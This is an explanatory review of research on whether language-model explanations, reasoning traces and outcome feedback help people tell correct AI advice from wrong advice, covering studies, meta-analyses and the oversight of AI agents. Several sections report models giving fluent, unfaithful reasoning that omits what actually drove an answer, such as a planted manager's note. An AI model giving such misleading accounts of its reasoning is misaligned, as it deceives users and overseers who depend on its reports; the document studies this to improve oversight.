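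A language model's explanation can be just as fluent when the answer is wrong. While preparing an experiment for *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT why the correct answer to each of 12 factual questions was correct and, separately, why the wrong answer was correct. Every justification was usable with only minor edits. A LIME chart can also accompany a wrong answer, but it at least reflects how the output responds to the inputs, whereas a language model can supply whatever reasons would normally go with the answer.

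A language model can write a reasoning trace, in which it works through a problem before answering, or a post-hoc explanation, which justifies an answer that already exists. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, note that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show users what seems to be a summary of the trace instead of the trace itself.

### Whether stated reasoning reflects what produced the answer

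*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) distinguishes three qualities of an explanation. An explanation is faithful if it reflects the computation behind the output, plausible if it seems coherent and understandable to people, and useful if it helps them achieve their goal, such as making a more accurate decision. Language models are very good at writing plausible explanations, but these are not necessarily faithful or useful.

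A reasoning trace may not be faithful, even though the model generates it before the answer. Researchers can test faithfulness by changing the input. Suppose a bank's model refuses a loan when the application includes a note saying that a senior manager favours refusal, but approves it when the note is removed. If the reasoning for the refusal mentions only the applicant's debts, it has left out something that affected the answer.

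Research on such omissions predates today's reasoning models. Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that step-by-step explanations can misrepresent the factors that determine a model's prediction. Palod and colleagues cite later work, including Chen, Benton and colleagues' 2025 paper *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, as evidence that the problem persists in models trained to reason at length. They also cite experiments from 2025 and 2026 in which models could answer correctly even when their traces did not make sense to a reader, and in which the correctness of the trace was only loosely related to the correctness of the answer. Users therefore cannot be sure whether an answer is right or wrong by checking the steps in its trace.

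These results show that stated reasoning is sometimes unfaithful, but not how often this happens in ordinary use. Planting a note shows only whether the stated reasoning mentions that note's influence. It is also uncertain whether existing measures of faithfulness are reliable, and part of Sun's thesis is a framework for checking them. Even when a trace is faithful, a summary of it may omit the step that mattered.

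Users do not seem to notice that a post-hoc explanation can differ from a model's actual reasoning. In an experiment by Palod and colleagues, one language model answered exam problems, and a different model wrote post-hoc explanations of the answers. People said these explanations helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer in 83% of cases, compared with 56.5% for the first model's actual reasoning traces.

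An unfaithful explanation can still help someone check a claim. Suppose a bank's model rejects a loan application because of a manager's note, but its explanation says that debt payments take up 45% of the applicant's income. The loan officer can compare that figure with the application. If the true figure is 25%, the officer has caught a mistake, even though the model never relied on the figure. This is why Fok and Weld put verifiability before faithfulness for single decisions. Faithfulness matters more to someone auditing the system, who couldn't learn from these explanations that the model was basing loan decisions on managers' notes.

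A faithful explanation can also fail to help. The trace might record exactly how the model reached a refusal, including the line where it misread a monthly income as an annual one, but the officer may overlook that line among several pages of correct arithmetic.

### Longer and more persuasive text

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people judge an answer by the content of its explanation, in which case extra text would affect their confidence only when it contained useful information. The 301 participants each read a language model's answers to 40 questions and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. Some questions were multiple-choice problems from academic subjects, and others were trivia.

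The researchers measured discrimination with the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer receives a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. They also calculated the AUC from the models' internal confidence, which participants could not see.

| | Model's internal confidence | People reading its normal explanations |
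|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o, trivia | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The models therefore had useful information about which answers were likely to be wrong, but their normal explanations conveyed little of it. People also overestimated the models' accuracy on the multiple-choice questions.

A second experiment varied the length of the explanations. The median length was 64 to 115 words for long explanations, depending on the model, and 24 to 34 words for short ones. The shortest responses gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure". People were more confident in answers with longer explanations, but the AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for responses with no reasons. The statistical analysis gave moderate evidence of no difference between these two AUCs.

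People responded sensibly to the phrases about certainty, trusting "I am not sure" less than "I am sure". Steyvers and colleagues then selected the judgements in which the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence. In this simulated condition, people distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones better than they had with normal explanations. All three models are now old, but the result fits the theory of the value of information, because a few words about the model's uncertainty gave readers information they could not work out for themselves, while another paragraph of reasons did not.

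Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, varied how persuasive the explanations were. Their 320 participants predicted either whether a person's income was above a threshold or whether a student would pass a course. Everyone saw GPT-4o's prediction, and three groups also saw an explanation that was neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive. The explanations appeared word by word to encourage reading. Participants made 20 decisions and learned the correct answer after each one.

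Only the neutral explanations clearly increased reliance compared with the prediction alone, and accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. The researchers had expected more persuasive text to increase reliance and lower accuracy. People who saw extremely persuasive text took longer to decide and did not follow the AI significantly more often, perhaps because the exaggerated language put them off.

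In an exploratory analysis by Marusich and colleagues, explanations seemed to increase reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on correct ones, which would explain why accuracy did not improve. They reported no statistical test of this pattern, so it remains a hypothesis for another experiment to test. They also generated explanations with newer models but did not show them to participants. They expected similar results because the new explanations were similar to the original ones.

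### Accepting correct and wrong answers

Three other experiments directly report how often people accepted correct and wrong advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), Mishra, Holstein and colleagues asked 240 people whether used car prices were reasonable or too high. Participants saw photographs, technical details and a verdict from GPT-5.1, and half of them also saw explanations. The researchers chose the cars so that 75% of the verdicts were correct.

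Kim and colleagues gave 308 people eight factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Half of the AI's answers were wrong. The researchers chose questions that most people get wrong on their own, so participants tended to find the wrong answers more believable.

Palod and colleagues used mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Their participants had finished high school, so they could follow an explanation but rarely solve the problem. Each participant judged whether eight answers were correct, half of which were wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement. Separate groups of 25 people saw the answer alone, a reasoning trace, a summary of the trace or a post-hoc explanation. A fifth group saw arguments for and against the answer.

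The table shows how acceptance changed when people saw an explanation. The figures for Kim and colleagues come from answers without links to sources. The values of *d′* are rough estimates from group averages.

| Task and explanation | Correct advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | *d′* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car prices, short text | 69.9% → 74.6% | 60.0% → 62.3% | 0.27 → 0.35 |
| Factual questions, paragraph | 67.2% → 78.2% | 78.2% → 82.8% | −0.33 → −0.17 |
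| Exam problems, post-hoc explanation | 60.4% → 74.0% | 54.2% → 58.0% | 0.16 → 0.44 |
| Exam problems, summary of trace | 60.4% → 66.0% | 54.2% → 51.0% | 0.16 → 0.39 |
| Exam problems, full trace | 60.4% → 75.0% | 54.2% → 54.0% | 0.16 → 0.57 |

The car experiment is a real example of the persuaded loan officer. Explanations raised accuracy by about three percentage points, which was statistically significant and confirmed the researchers' prediction. But the experiment did not detect a difference between how explanations affected acceptance of correct advice and how they affected acceptance of wrong advice, so Mishra and colleagues warn against concluding that explanations helped people distinguish between them. Even with explanations, people were right only about 65% of the time, and would have been right 75% of the time if they had always followed the AI.

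Some participants in the car experiment also saw separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the technical details. People followed the AI more when the two verdicts agreed, whether it was right or wrong, but their decisions did not change when the verdicts conflicted. The researchers had made the AI equally accurate in both situations, so agreement was not a sign of accuracy. But participants did not know this, and in ordinary life it is often sensible to be more confident when two sources agree.

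The exam results are harder to interpret than Palod and colleagues suggest when they conclude that traces and post-hoc explanations persuade people without informing them. Half of the answers in their experiment were wrong, so someone who accepts answers blindly will be right 50% of the time on average, however many they accept. Accuracy was 53.8% with the answer alone, 58.3% with post-hoc explanations and 60.4% with traces. People who saw traces accepted many more correct answers and no more wrong ones, which suggests they were better at telling the two apart. The group without explanations also did worst on the researchers' own measure of false trust, the share of accepted answers that were wrong.

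Each percentage in that experiment comes from only about a hundred judgements, so both readings are uncertain. When people said that a trace had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer, they accepted the answer 87% of the time and correctly judged whether it was right 56% of the time. When they said that the trace had not helped, they accepted the answer only 36% of the time and judged it correctly 67% of the time. Most of the answers in this second group were wrong. A confused trace may therefore be a useful warning, which a polished summary could remove.

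*d′* rises at least slightly in all five rows of the table. Explanations by language models may slightly improve discrimination between correct and wrong answers, but the individual experiments are too small to confirm this. The increase in acceptance of correct answers is much clearer than any reduction in acceptance of wrong ones.

### Sources, contradictions and evidence

Kim and colleagues also tested links to sources. Without an explanation, links raised acceptance of correct answers from 67% to 73% and lowered acceptance of wrong answers from 78% to 68%. Designers want this pattern, and the effect of links, unlike that of explanations, differed significantly between correct and wrong answers. When people saw both links and an explanation, they accepted 80% of the correct answers and 77% of the wrong ones, so adding the explanation reversed much of the drop in acceptance of wrong answers.

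Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked a link, and people clicked in only about a quarter of the cases where links were available. When the AI was wrong, those who clicked gave the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who did not. People chose whether to click, so some of this difference may exist because careful participants were more likely to do so. The links were also unusually good, since they generally led to accurate and relevant pages even when the AI's answer was wrong.

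People also accepted fewer wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself (70%) than when it was consistent (83%). In one contradictory response, the AI wrote that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent. The researchers had not planned these contradictions, which appeared in three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers and in none for correct answers, so they cannot separate the effect of the contradictions from that of the questions. A better language model might still give wrong answers but contradict itself less, and users would lose this clue.

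People are more likely to look at evidence that is already on the screen. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people to assess an AI's verdicts on eight factual claims. Participants could use the verdict or ask for more research. One group saw explanations of the verdict, another saw explanations of the AI's uncertainty, and a third saw only the verdict and a certainty score. All three groups could click to open two evidence documents in the same window.

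| | Certainty score only | Verdict explained | Uncertainty explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used correct verdicts | 72.8% | 76.1% | 71.4% |
| Used wrong verdicts | 35.5% | 39.5% | 32.1% |
| Participants who opened all the evidence documents | 83% | 57% | 55% |

The explanations made no significant difference to how often people used the AI's verdicts, whether the verdicts were correct or wrong. *d′* was about 1 in all three groups, far higher than in the experiments above. Participants said they used the evidence more than any other information, and some spotted errors in the AI's logic by comparing its explanation with the documents.

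People who had an explanation were less likely to open all the evidence. This did not make their performance worse here, perhaps because the explanations quoted or summarised the documents. If an explanation misrepresented the evidence, leaving some of it unopened would be dangerous. The high *d′* is not strictly comparable with the other results, because asking for more research is a milder response than rejecting the AI's answer and can be reasonable even when the AI is right.

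### Finding the faulty step

Checking a reasoning trace involves more than a single judgement about the answer, since the user has to find the step that went wrong. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, had 50 people at a university examine GPT-5's reasoning in six formats. The problems involved arithmetic, facts or logic, and most traces were about four steps long. The researchers inserted one error into some of the traces and recorded whether people found it. Three of the formats show the main result:

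| | Plain step-by-step reasoning | Plan, then solution | Series of smaller problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred overall | 22% | 26% | 22% |
| Located the inserted error | 95.5% | 57.1% | 90.5% |
| Reported an error in a correct trace | 7.7% | 19.2% | 20.8% |

People found errors most reliably in plain step-by-step reasoning, although slightly more of them preferred a plan followed by a solution. The difference was only two people, which is too few to show that users like the wrong format. Their preferences were, however, a poor guide to how well they would find errors. Participants most often chose the series of smaller problems as the best format for locating errors, but it produced the most false alarms.

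Lim and colleagues inserted errors that a reader could point to, such as a wrong sum or a false premise. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), a study of flawed reasoning chains, found that omitted steps were the hardest errors to detect, presumably because there is no incorrect text to spot. People's trust in the model depended mainly on whether they agreed with its answer, even when the reasoning was flawed. Users who already agree with the answer may therefore have little motivation to examine the reasoning.

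The features that expert users look for in an explanation also differ from those that indicate a correct answer. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) studied 23 experienced quiz players who competed in teams with 16 AI systems. In one part of the game, teams decided whether to let an AI answer on its own or to silence it. They made this delegation decision before seeing the answer, so no explanation could help, and they relied mainly on the AI's recent accuracy. Eight of the nine teams scored more points by silencing AIs than they would have by leaving them all active, though they rarely silenced them at the best moment.

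In the other part, each team agreed on an answer, saw answers from two AIs with confidence scores and explanations, and then gave a final answer. Teams were right 43% of the time before seeing the AIs and 82% afterwards. Someone who always knew which of the two AIs to believe would have scored 78%, so this is a clear case of human-AI synergy. The question writers had tried to produce this synergy by choosing questions that exploited the different weaknesses of people and AI.

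Explanations seem to have had little influence. When teams revised an answer, the main reason was the AIs' agreement in 55% of cases, the players' own knowledge in 35%, and the explanations in 4%. As with the car prices, people treated agreement as strong evidence. If one AI repeated a team's wrong answer, the team failed to adopt the other AI's correct answer 64.5% of the time.

Gor and colleagues then compared 57 features of the explanations. Coherent reasoning and a good understanding of the question were among the best predictors that the AI was right. Players tended to choose explanations that contained quotations and were worded like the question. Citing specific evidence from the question was the only feature among the best predictors of both correctness and players' choices. The study was observational, so easier questions may have produced both better explanations and more correct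 answers. Still, users can spot quotations quickly, while judging whether reasoning is coherent takes effort and sometimes knowledge they lack.

### Judging an agent's work

An AI agent carries out a task over many steps, for example by searching websites, editing files or running programs. If an agent prepares a loan decision, it may collect bank statements, calculate the applicant's income, apply the bank's rules and draft a letter. If it misreads one of the statements, every later step may still be correct and the letter may look reasonable.

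Checking every step is difficult even with a reliable agent. If each step has a 1% chance of error, independently of the others, a 50-step task has about a 40% chance of containing at least one error. A user who wrongly suspects 5% of the correct steps will raise two or three false alarms per task and may soon stop checking.

In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an agent that produced correct work, visible failures or silent defects (errors with no obvious sign). Participants often felt very confident when they missed silent defects. Some made only generic checks, some never produced the evidence that would have revealed the problem, and some saw such evidence but misinterpreted it. A program can run without crashing and still calculate the wrong total. In these cases, the user needs to know which test would expose a mistake, and a fluent account of what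 the agent did may not include that information.

More organised records of an agent's work have so far saved people time without clearly improving their judgement. *AgentGUI* (2026) describes a display for long tasks. With it, eight people answered questions about an agent's work in 90 seconds on average, compared with 145 seconds with an existing display. The questions tested whether people could find information, not whether they could detect mistakes. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three studies of an agent that operates a computer. People missed small but important errors when they reviewed a long list of steps with summaries. With a new display that stated the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, people found errors faster and became more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully change. Longer explanations of single answers also raised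 confidence without a matching gain in discrimination.

Another approach is to involve the user while the agent is working. *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026) describes an agent that divides its work into steps and records each decision in spreadsheet cells, where the user can inspect or change it. A formula has an advantage over a free-text explanation because it produces the number beside it, so it cannot be an unfaithful account of the calculation. In a comparison with an ordinary agent, 16 people used the system. The researchers conclude that it let participants catch errors that a review at the end would have missed. The study is too small to show how much of the benefit came from the visible steps and how much from the extra attention they gave the task.

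*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) criticises research on oversight for relying mostly on artificial checking tasks or purely conceptual arguments. *d′* is harder to calculate for real tasks because someone must first decide which steps were wrong and which errors mattered. Until researchers calculate it for long tasks with known errors, it will remain unclear whether any account of an agent's work helps users distinguish sound results from flawed ones, or only helps them review all results faster and with more confidence.

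## Pooled results and the role of feedback

Many of the experiments described so far were too small to tell a slight benefit from none. A meta-analysis reduces this problem by combining results from many experiments and giving more weight to the more precise ones. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment reported the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together.

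### What the pooled figures compare

Some experiments measured accuracy, others the size of errors or the quality of a piece of work. To put them on one scale, Vaccaro and colleagues converted each result into Hedges' *g*:

*g* = *J* × (average of the first group − average of the second group) ÷ *s*

Here *s* is the standard deviation, which measures how widely scores spread within the groups, and *J* is a number slightly below 1 that corrects for small samples. If loan officers with AI advice average 75%, the AI alone gets 78% and the standard deviation is 10 points, *g* is about −0.3.

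The first group is always people working with AI. For human augmentation, the comparison is with people working alone. For synergy, it is with people alone or the AI alone, whichever did better on average in that experiment. The two measures can point in opposite directions, as in experiments by Cabrera and colleagues that the meta-analysis discusses:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together | Augmentation | Synergy |
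|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | +14 points | −4 points |
| Bird photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% | +9 points | +9 points |

Participants must have had some ability to tell which advice to follow, because they could not have reached the 90% on birds by blindly following the AI or by ignoring it.

Across all the experiments, *g* was 0.64 for augmentation and −0.23 for synergy (95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). AI advice usually helped people, but people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. Synergy depended heavily on which was better alone. It was 0.46 when people were and −0.54 when the AI was. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at deciding when to trust their own judgement.

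Experiments with and without explanations did not differ significantly in augmentation or synergy. Vaccaro and colleagues concluded that researchers might pay less attention to explanations and more to the choice of task and the division of labour. This conclusion goes further than the evidence, because their test compares different experiments, and nearly all the variation in synergy came from real differences between results, not from sampling error. One kind of explanation could also work even if the average over many kinds shows no significant difference.

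*A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) is smaller but tested explanations more directly, by comparing separate groups within the same experiment. It drew on nine articles that measured accuracy in classification tasks.

| Comparison | Results pooled | Standardised difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI advice with explanations, against no AI | 33 | 0.59 | 0.39 to 0.79 |
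| AI advice with explanations, against the AI's prediction alone | 11 | 0.07 | −0.15 to 0.30 |

People who received AI advice with explanations did much better than people working alone, but not measurably better than people who saw only the AI's prediction. The interval for the second comparison does not rule out a modest benefit. Schemmer and colleagues also counted confidence scores as explanations, so the result does not isolate the effect of giving reasons.

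Generative AI has not changed the overall pattern. In *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), AI agents searched the literature, read the papers and extracted 1,955 results from 420 of them. Augmentation was 0.53. Synergy was −0.35, but this figure is based on only 171 results because few experiments tested the AI alone. This time, explanations were associated with greater augmentation (*p* = 0.002), but the paper reports no such association with synergy. This could happen if explanations merely made people more willing to follow an AI that performed better than they did. However, the finding is exploratory, and the researchers did not correct for the number of factors they tested.

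### Explanations with and without feedback

Outcome feedback means telling the user the correct answer after each decision. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) reviewed the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis and found that only ten included outcome feedback and none varied it experimentally. In the typical study, people made about 30 decisions in a single session, without practice or feedback.

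The table shows the estimated synergy, with 95% credible intervals in brackets. If the statistical model is right, each interval has a 95% probability of containing the true value.

| | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All results | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) | 0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) |
| Results with explanations | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) | 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) |

Among results with explanations, the estimated difference between feedback and no feedback was 0.60 (0 to 0.94). Among results without explanations, feedback made no clear difference. Berger and colleagues conclude that explanations increase synergy mainly when people can use feedback to learn how reliable the AI is. Their evidence that explanations without feedback are associated with negative synergy is fairly strong, but their evidence that feedback makes synergy positive is much weaker, since the interval around 0.30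 includes zero.

### How feedback could make an explanation useful

Suppose the loan system is right on 80 of 100 applications. It cites existing debts in 80 cases, and 72 of those recommendations are right. It cites a short credit history in the other 20, and only 8 of those are right. Both reasons sound sensible, so an officer who never learns the outcomes has no grounds for treating them differently. An officer who gets feedback may notice that the system is usually wrong when it cites a short credit history. By rejecting only those recommendations, the officer would get 72 + 12 = 84 applications right, four more than the system alone. With feedback but no explanations, the officer would learn only that the system is right four times in five, unless they spotted the pattern in the applications themselves.

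The explanation here serves as a cue, so it need not be persuasive or even faithful, as long as it tends to look different when the advice is wrong. To learn the cue, the officer needs errors that follow a pattern, explanations that reveal the pattern, and prompt feedback on enough cases. In a typical experiment with 30 decisions, only about six recommendations would cite a short credit history. Feedback can also give participants the information that Hullman, Kale and Hartline found missing from most experiments.

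Late feedback is harder to use. *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (2026) describes a game in which players received recommendations from several AI advisers at each decision. Players could not tell from a poor final score which adviser had been wrong. A bank that learns of a default three years after making the loan has a similar problem.

A comparison between papers cannot show that people learned in this way. Studies with feedback also used different tasks, participants and AI systems, and any of these could have raised synergy. When Berger and colleagues added other study characteristics to their analysis one at a time, the direction of the effect stayed the same. But only four of the ten papers with feedback tested explanations, and they supplied just 24 results.

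Two of those four papers, by Alufaisan and Marusich and by Bansal and colleagues, found no significant overall benefit from explanations. Participants in the Bansal study were also about as accurate as the AI, which makes synergy easier to achieve with or without explanations. The positive estimate may therefore be due more to the choice of tasks than to combining explanations with feedback.

### Experiments that varied feedback

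Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI*, varied both explanations and feedback with 1,511 people across two experiments. Participants estimated the probability that couples who had met at a speed-dating event would want a second date. They first judged 12 couples without help, then saw the AI's estimate for each and could revise their own. The AI was about 79% accurate. Some participants saw no explanation, some saw a chart of what influenced the AI's estimates in general, and some saw a chart of what influenced its estimate for the couple in question. Within each group, some people learned the outcome after each revised estimate and others did not.

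The researchers measured reliance by the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (AI's estimate − first estimate)

Someone who changes their estimate from 40% to 60% after seeing the AI's estimate of 80% has given the advice a weight of 0.5. A weight above 1 means the person went beyond the AI's estimate, and a negative weight means they moved away from it.

Feedback raised the weight of advice by about 0.3 standard deviations in both experiments. Explanations had smaller effects, most of them not significant. Feedback reduced people's errors in the first experiment but not significantly in the second, and explanations did not reduce them in either. The combination of feedback and explanations matters for Berger and colleagues' argument, but the effect of feedback did not detectably depend on whether people saw an explanation.

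Accuracy may have improved so little because feedback pushed people in both directions. The share of answers that went beyond the AI's estimate rose from 8.5% to 21.3%, and the share that moved away from it rose from 3.2% to 6.6%. People also had little chance to learn from the charts, because an AI with 79% accuracy makes two or three mistakes on 12 couples, too few to show what its explanations look like when it is wrong.

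In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested feedback with language models. Participants answered difficult questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI adviser. In the first four conversations, the adviser argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. The researchers then measured how often it persuaded people in the fifth.

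With feedback, people followed advice 67% of the time when it came from the adviser that had always been right and 21% of the time when it came from the one that had always been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, and Jones and colleagues conclude that the two advisers were equally persuasive. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) reports another experiment without feedback, in which people showed no overall learning as they received more AI recommendations.

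One of Jones and colleagues' experiments varied feedback directly and compared conversations with hints that only named an answer. A good record did not increase the persuasiveness of conversations significantly more than that of hints. People could apparently learn which adviser to trust without hearing reasons.

Participants were much less able to tell which of the adviser's claims to trust. In the final conversation, the adviser argued for the right answer with some participants and the wrong one with others. Arguments for the right answer were more persuasive only when participants were already very confident in their own answer, and hints toward the right answer were no more persuasive than hints toward the wrong one. Feedback therefore calibrated trust on average but did little to help participants tell right claims from wrong ones. The questions may have been too hard for them to do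 so, since people in a preliminary test got only 47% right when choosing between two options.

People also do not always revise their opinion of the AI after feedback. In *The Belief Update Gate*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) reanalysed data from 240 people who used AI for grammar, travel planning and questions about images. After every decision, participants learned whether the AI had been right and estimated how likely it was to be right in future. The estimate did not change in 67.3% of cases. Participants may have ignored the feedback, or they may have made sensible changes that were too small to report. For example, someone who puts the AI's accuracy at 70%, and gives that belief the weight of ten past observations, should move only to about 73% after a correct answer and 64% after a wrong one.

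### Abandoning explanations or giving users a chance to learn

Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, argue that post-hoc explanations of complex models cannot reliably calibrate trust and that the field needs a different programme. Their empirical argument is that people often take the mere presence of an explanation as a sign of competence. They also argue on conceptual grounds that an explanation faithful to a large neural network would be too complex for its users, while one simple enough to understand would leave out or misrepresent what the network did.

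They also pose a dilemma for methods, such as LIME, that explain one model with a simpler one. If the simple model matches the original completely, the original was already understandable and did not need the simple one. If it does not match, users need another model to explain the difference, and so on without end.

This dilemma arises only if an explanation must be complete to be useful. The officer who learned to distrust the system's refusals when they were based on a short credit history needed only a cue that tended to accompany its mistakes. It is an empirical question whether real explanations contain such cues and whether people can learn them.

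Afroogh and colleagues propose that experts test and certify AI systems instead. They point out that doctors prescribe paracetamol although nobody fully understands how it works. Certification can establish how often a system is right, but a loan officer also needs to know which recommendations are wrong. The proposal partly meets this need, since it includes prompts that make users consider why a recommendation might be mistaken, as well as expert checks of individual outputs. Afroogh and colleagues reject the milder reform of having experts check the explanations, because an expert's approval does not make an unfaithful explanation faithful.

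Berger and colleagues draw almost the opposite lesson. They argue that researchers have underestimated what people and AI can do together because most experiments gave participants no chance to learn. Neither side sets out a decisive test, but their positions imply different results:

| Experiment | If explanations cannot calibrate trust | If participants lacked a chance to learn |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback on a few cases | People learn roughly how accurate the AI is, with or without explanations | The same |
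| Feedback on many cases, with errors that leave a pattern in the explanations | Explanations add nothing to feedback, or make people accept more advice of every kind | Explanations with feedback produce a higher *d′* than feedback alone |
| New cases after the feedback stops | People who see explanations are no better at catching mistakes | People still distrust the explanations that used to go with mistakes |

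The experiments by Ahn and colleagues and by Jones and colleagues belong in the first row, so they cannot show which of the two positions is right. Chen and colleagues' labelled examples give the second position some support, because they show the true answers to similar cases, which is a form of feedback built into the explanation. It is an open question whether explanations combined with feedback on many cases help people tell correct advice from wrong advice better than feedback alone.

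## How trust changes with repeated use

A loan officer who uses the same system every day sees far more of its advice than participants in a short experiment, so the officer's trust has time to adjust. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, describe four properties of well-adjusted trust. Many later researchers have adopted their definition of trust, in which the user is uncertain and vulnerable, with something to lose if the system does not help.

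| Property | Meaning | A loan officer who lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration | The level of trust matches what the system can do | Expects 95% accuracy from a system that is right 80% of the time |
| Resolution | Trust varies as much as the system's capability does | Trusts the system about 80% everywhere, although its accuracy ranges from 60% to 95% |
| Functional specificity | Trust attaches to particular functions of the system | Trusts it equally on mortgages and business loans, although it is much worse at business loans |
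| Temporal specificity | Trust follows changes in capability over time and between situations | Trusts it as before when a recession makes its training data out of date |

When the automated navigation system on the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours. A crew can have good reasons to trust a navigation system in general, but those reasons do not help them when the system fails.

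A person's trust can match a system's average accuracy without helping them find its mistakes. Suppose two loan officers rate their confidence in each of a system's 100 recommendations, 80 of which are correct. The first officer is 80% confident in every recommendation. The second is 95% confident in 80 of them, of which 76 are correct, and 20% confident in the other 20, of which 4 are correct. Both officers' average confidence is 80%, which matches the system's accuracy. The first officer has no reason to overrule any particular recommendation, so accepts them all and gets 80 applications right. The second rejects the 20 doubtful recommendations, accepts the rest, and gets 76 + 16 = 92 right.

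Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* describes a similar problem outside the laboratory, in which people keep trusting AI's answers even when they know that the systems can be wrong. A lawyer may know that some citations are false but not which ones. Courts have fined lawyers and dismissed appeals over fake citations.

Lee and See also distinguish three kinds of information that can support trust: a system's performance, the process by which it works, and the purpose its designers built it for. A record of past loans shows performance, while an explanation describes process. An officer who understood the process well could, in principle, see that it did not suit a particular application before the outcome was known. The question is whether people learn to do this with practice.

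### Questionnaires, ratings and behaviour

Researchers measure trust mainly by giving people a questionnaire about the whole system, asking them to rate their trust in each output, or observing whether they follow the system's advice. These methods often give different results.

*Trust and Reliance in XAI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2022) compares two experiments on explainable AI (XAI). Lai and Tan defined trust as the share of the AI's predictions that people followed, and found that explanations raised it. Cheng and colleagues measured trust with a questionnaire, and found that showing people how a university admissions algorithm worked improved their understanding of it but did not change their trust. Both teams said they were measuring trust, but Lai and Tan measured a behaviour and Cheng and colleagues measured an attitude, so their findings need not conflict.

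Lee and See explain why trust in a system can differ from reliance on it. Beliefs about the system shape trust, and trust shapes the intention to rely on it, but people act on that intention only if circumstances allow. Workload, confidence in their own ability and lack of time can all affect whether they do. Scharowski and colleagues cite a 2003 experiment by Dzindolet and colleagues in which people rated some decision aids as more trustworthy than others but were equally likely to rely on all of them.

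People with high trust in automation can still be vigilant. Lee and See report a study in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency about automation detected 53.4% of its failures, compared with 18.7% for low scorers. They suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to the situation, but say this needs more research.

The choice of measure also affects what counts as research on trust. Benk, Kerstan and colleagues (2024), in *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI*, found 1,156 empirical articles that measured trust. They included articles that recorded behaviour if the researchers called it trust, but left out those that measured only "reliance". They could therefore include one experiment and leave out another that recorded the same behaviour.

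Patricia Kahr's doctoral thesis, *The Dynamics of Trust and Reliance in Human-AI Interactions* (2025), reports several studies of repeated use in which trust and reliance were related but changed differently over time. A single questionnaire at the end of an experiment cannot detect this difference.

### What experience could teach

A simple statistical model shows how much a user could learn from outcomes. The user's initial belief about the system is equivalent to having already seen *a* correct recommendations and *b* wrong ones. After *s* more correct outcomes and *f* more wrong ones,

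expected reliability = (*a* + *s*) ÷ (*a* + *b* + *s* + *f*)

The table shows three users of a system that is right 80% of the time.

| Initial belief | At the start | After 15 cases, 12 correct | After 150 cases, 120 correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| No firm view (*a* = 1, *b* = 1) | 50% | 76% | 80% |
| Firm doubts (*a* = 5, *b* = 5) | 50% | 68% | 78% |
| High hopes (*a* = 9, *b* = 1) | 90% | 84% | 81% |

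The users still disagree by up to 16 percentage points after 15 cases, mostly because they started with different beliefs, but those initial beliefs hardly matter after 150 cases.

In this model, a mistake can change the estimate of reliability much more than a success. If the expected reliability is *r* and the evidence so far amounts to *n* cases, a correct recommendation raises the estimate by (1 − *r*) ÷ (*n* + 1), while a wrong one lowers it by *r* ÷ (*n* + 1). When *r* is 80%, a mistake moves the estimate four times as far as a success. People who react more strongly to mistakes than to successes may be reasoning well, because a mistake by a fairly reliable system is more surprising.

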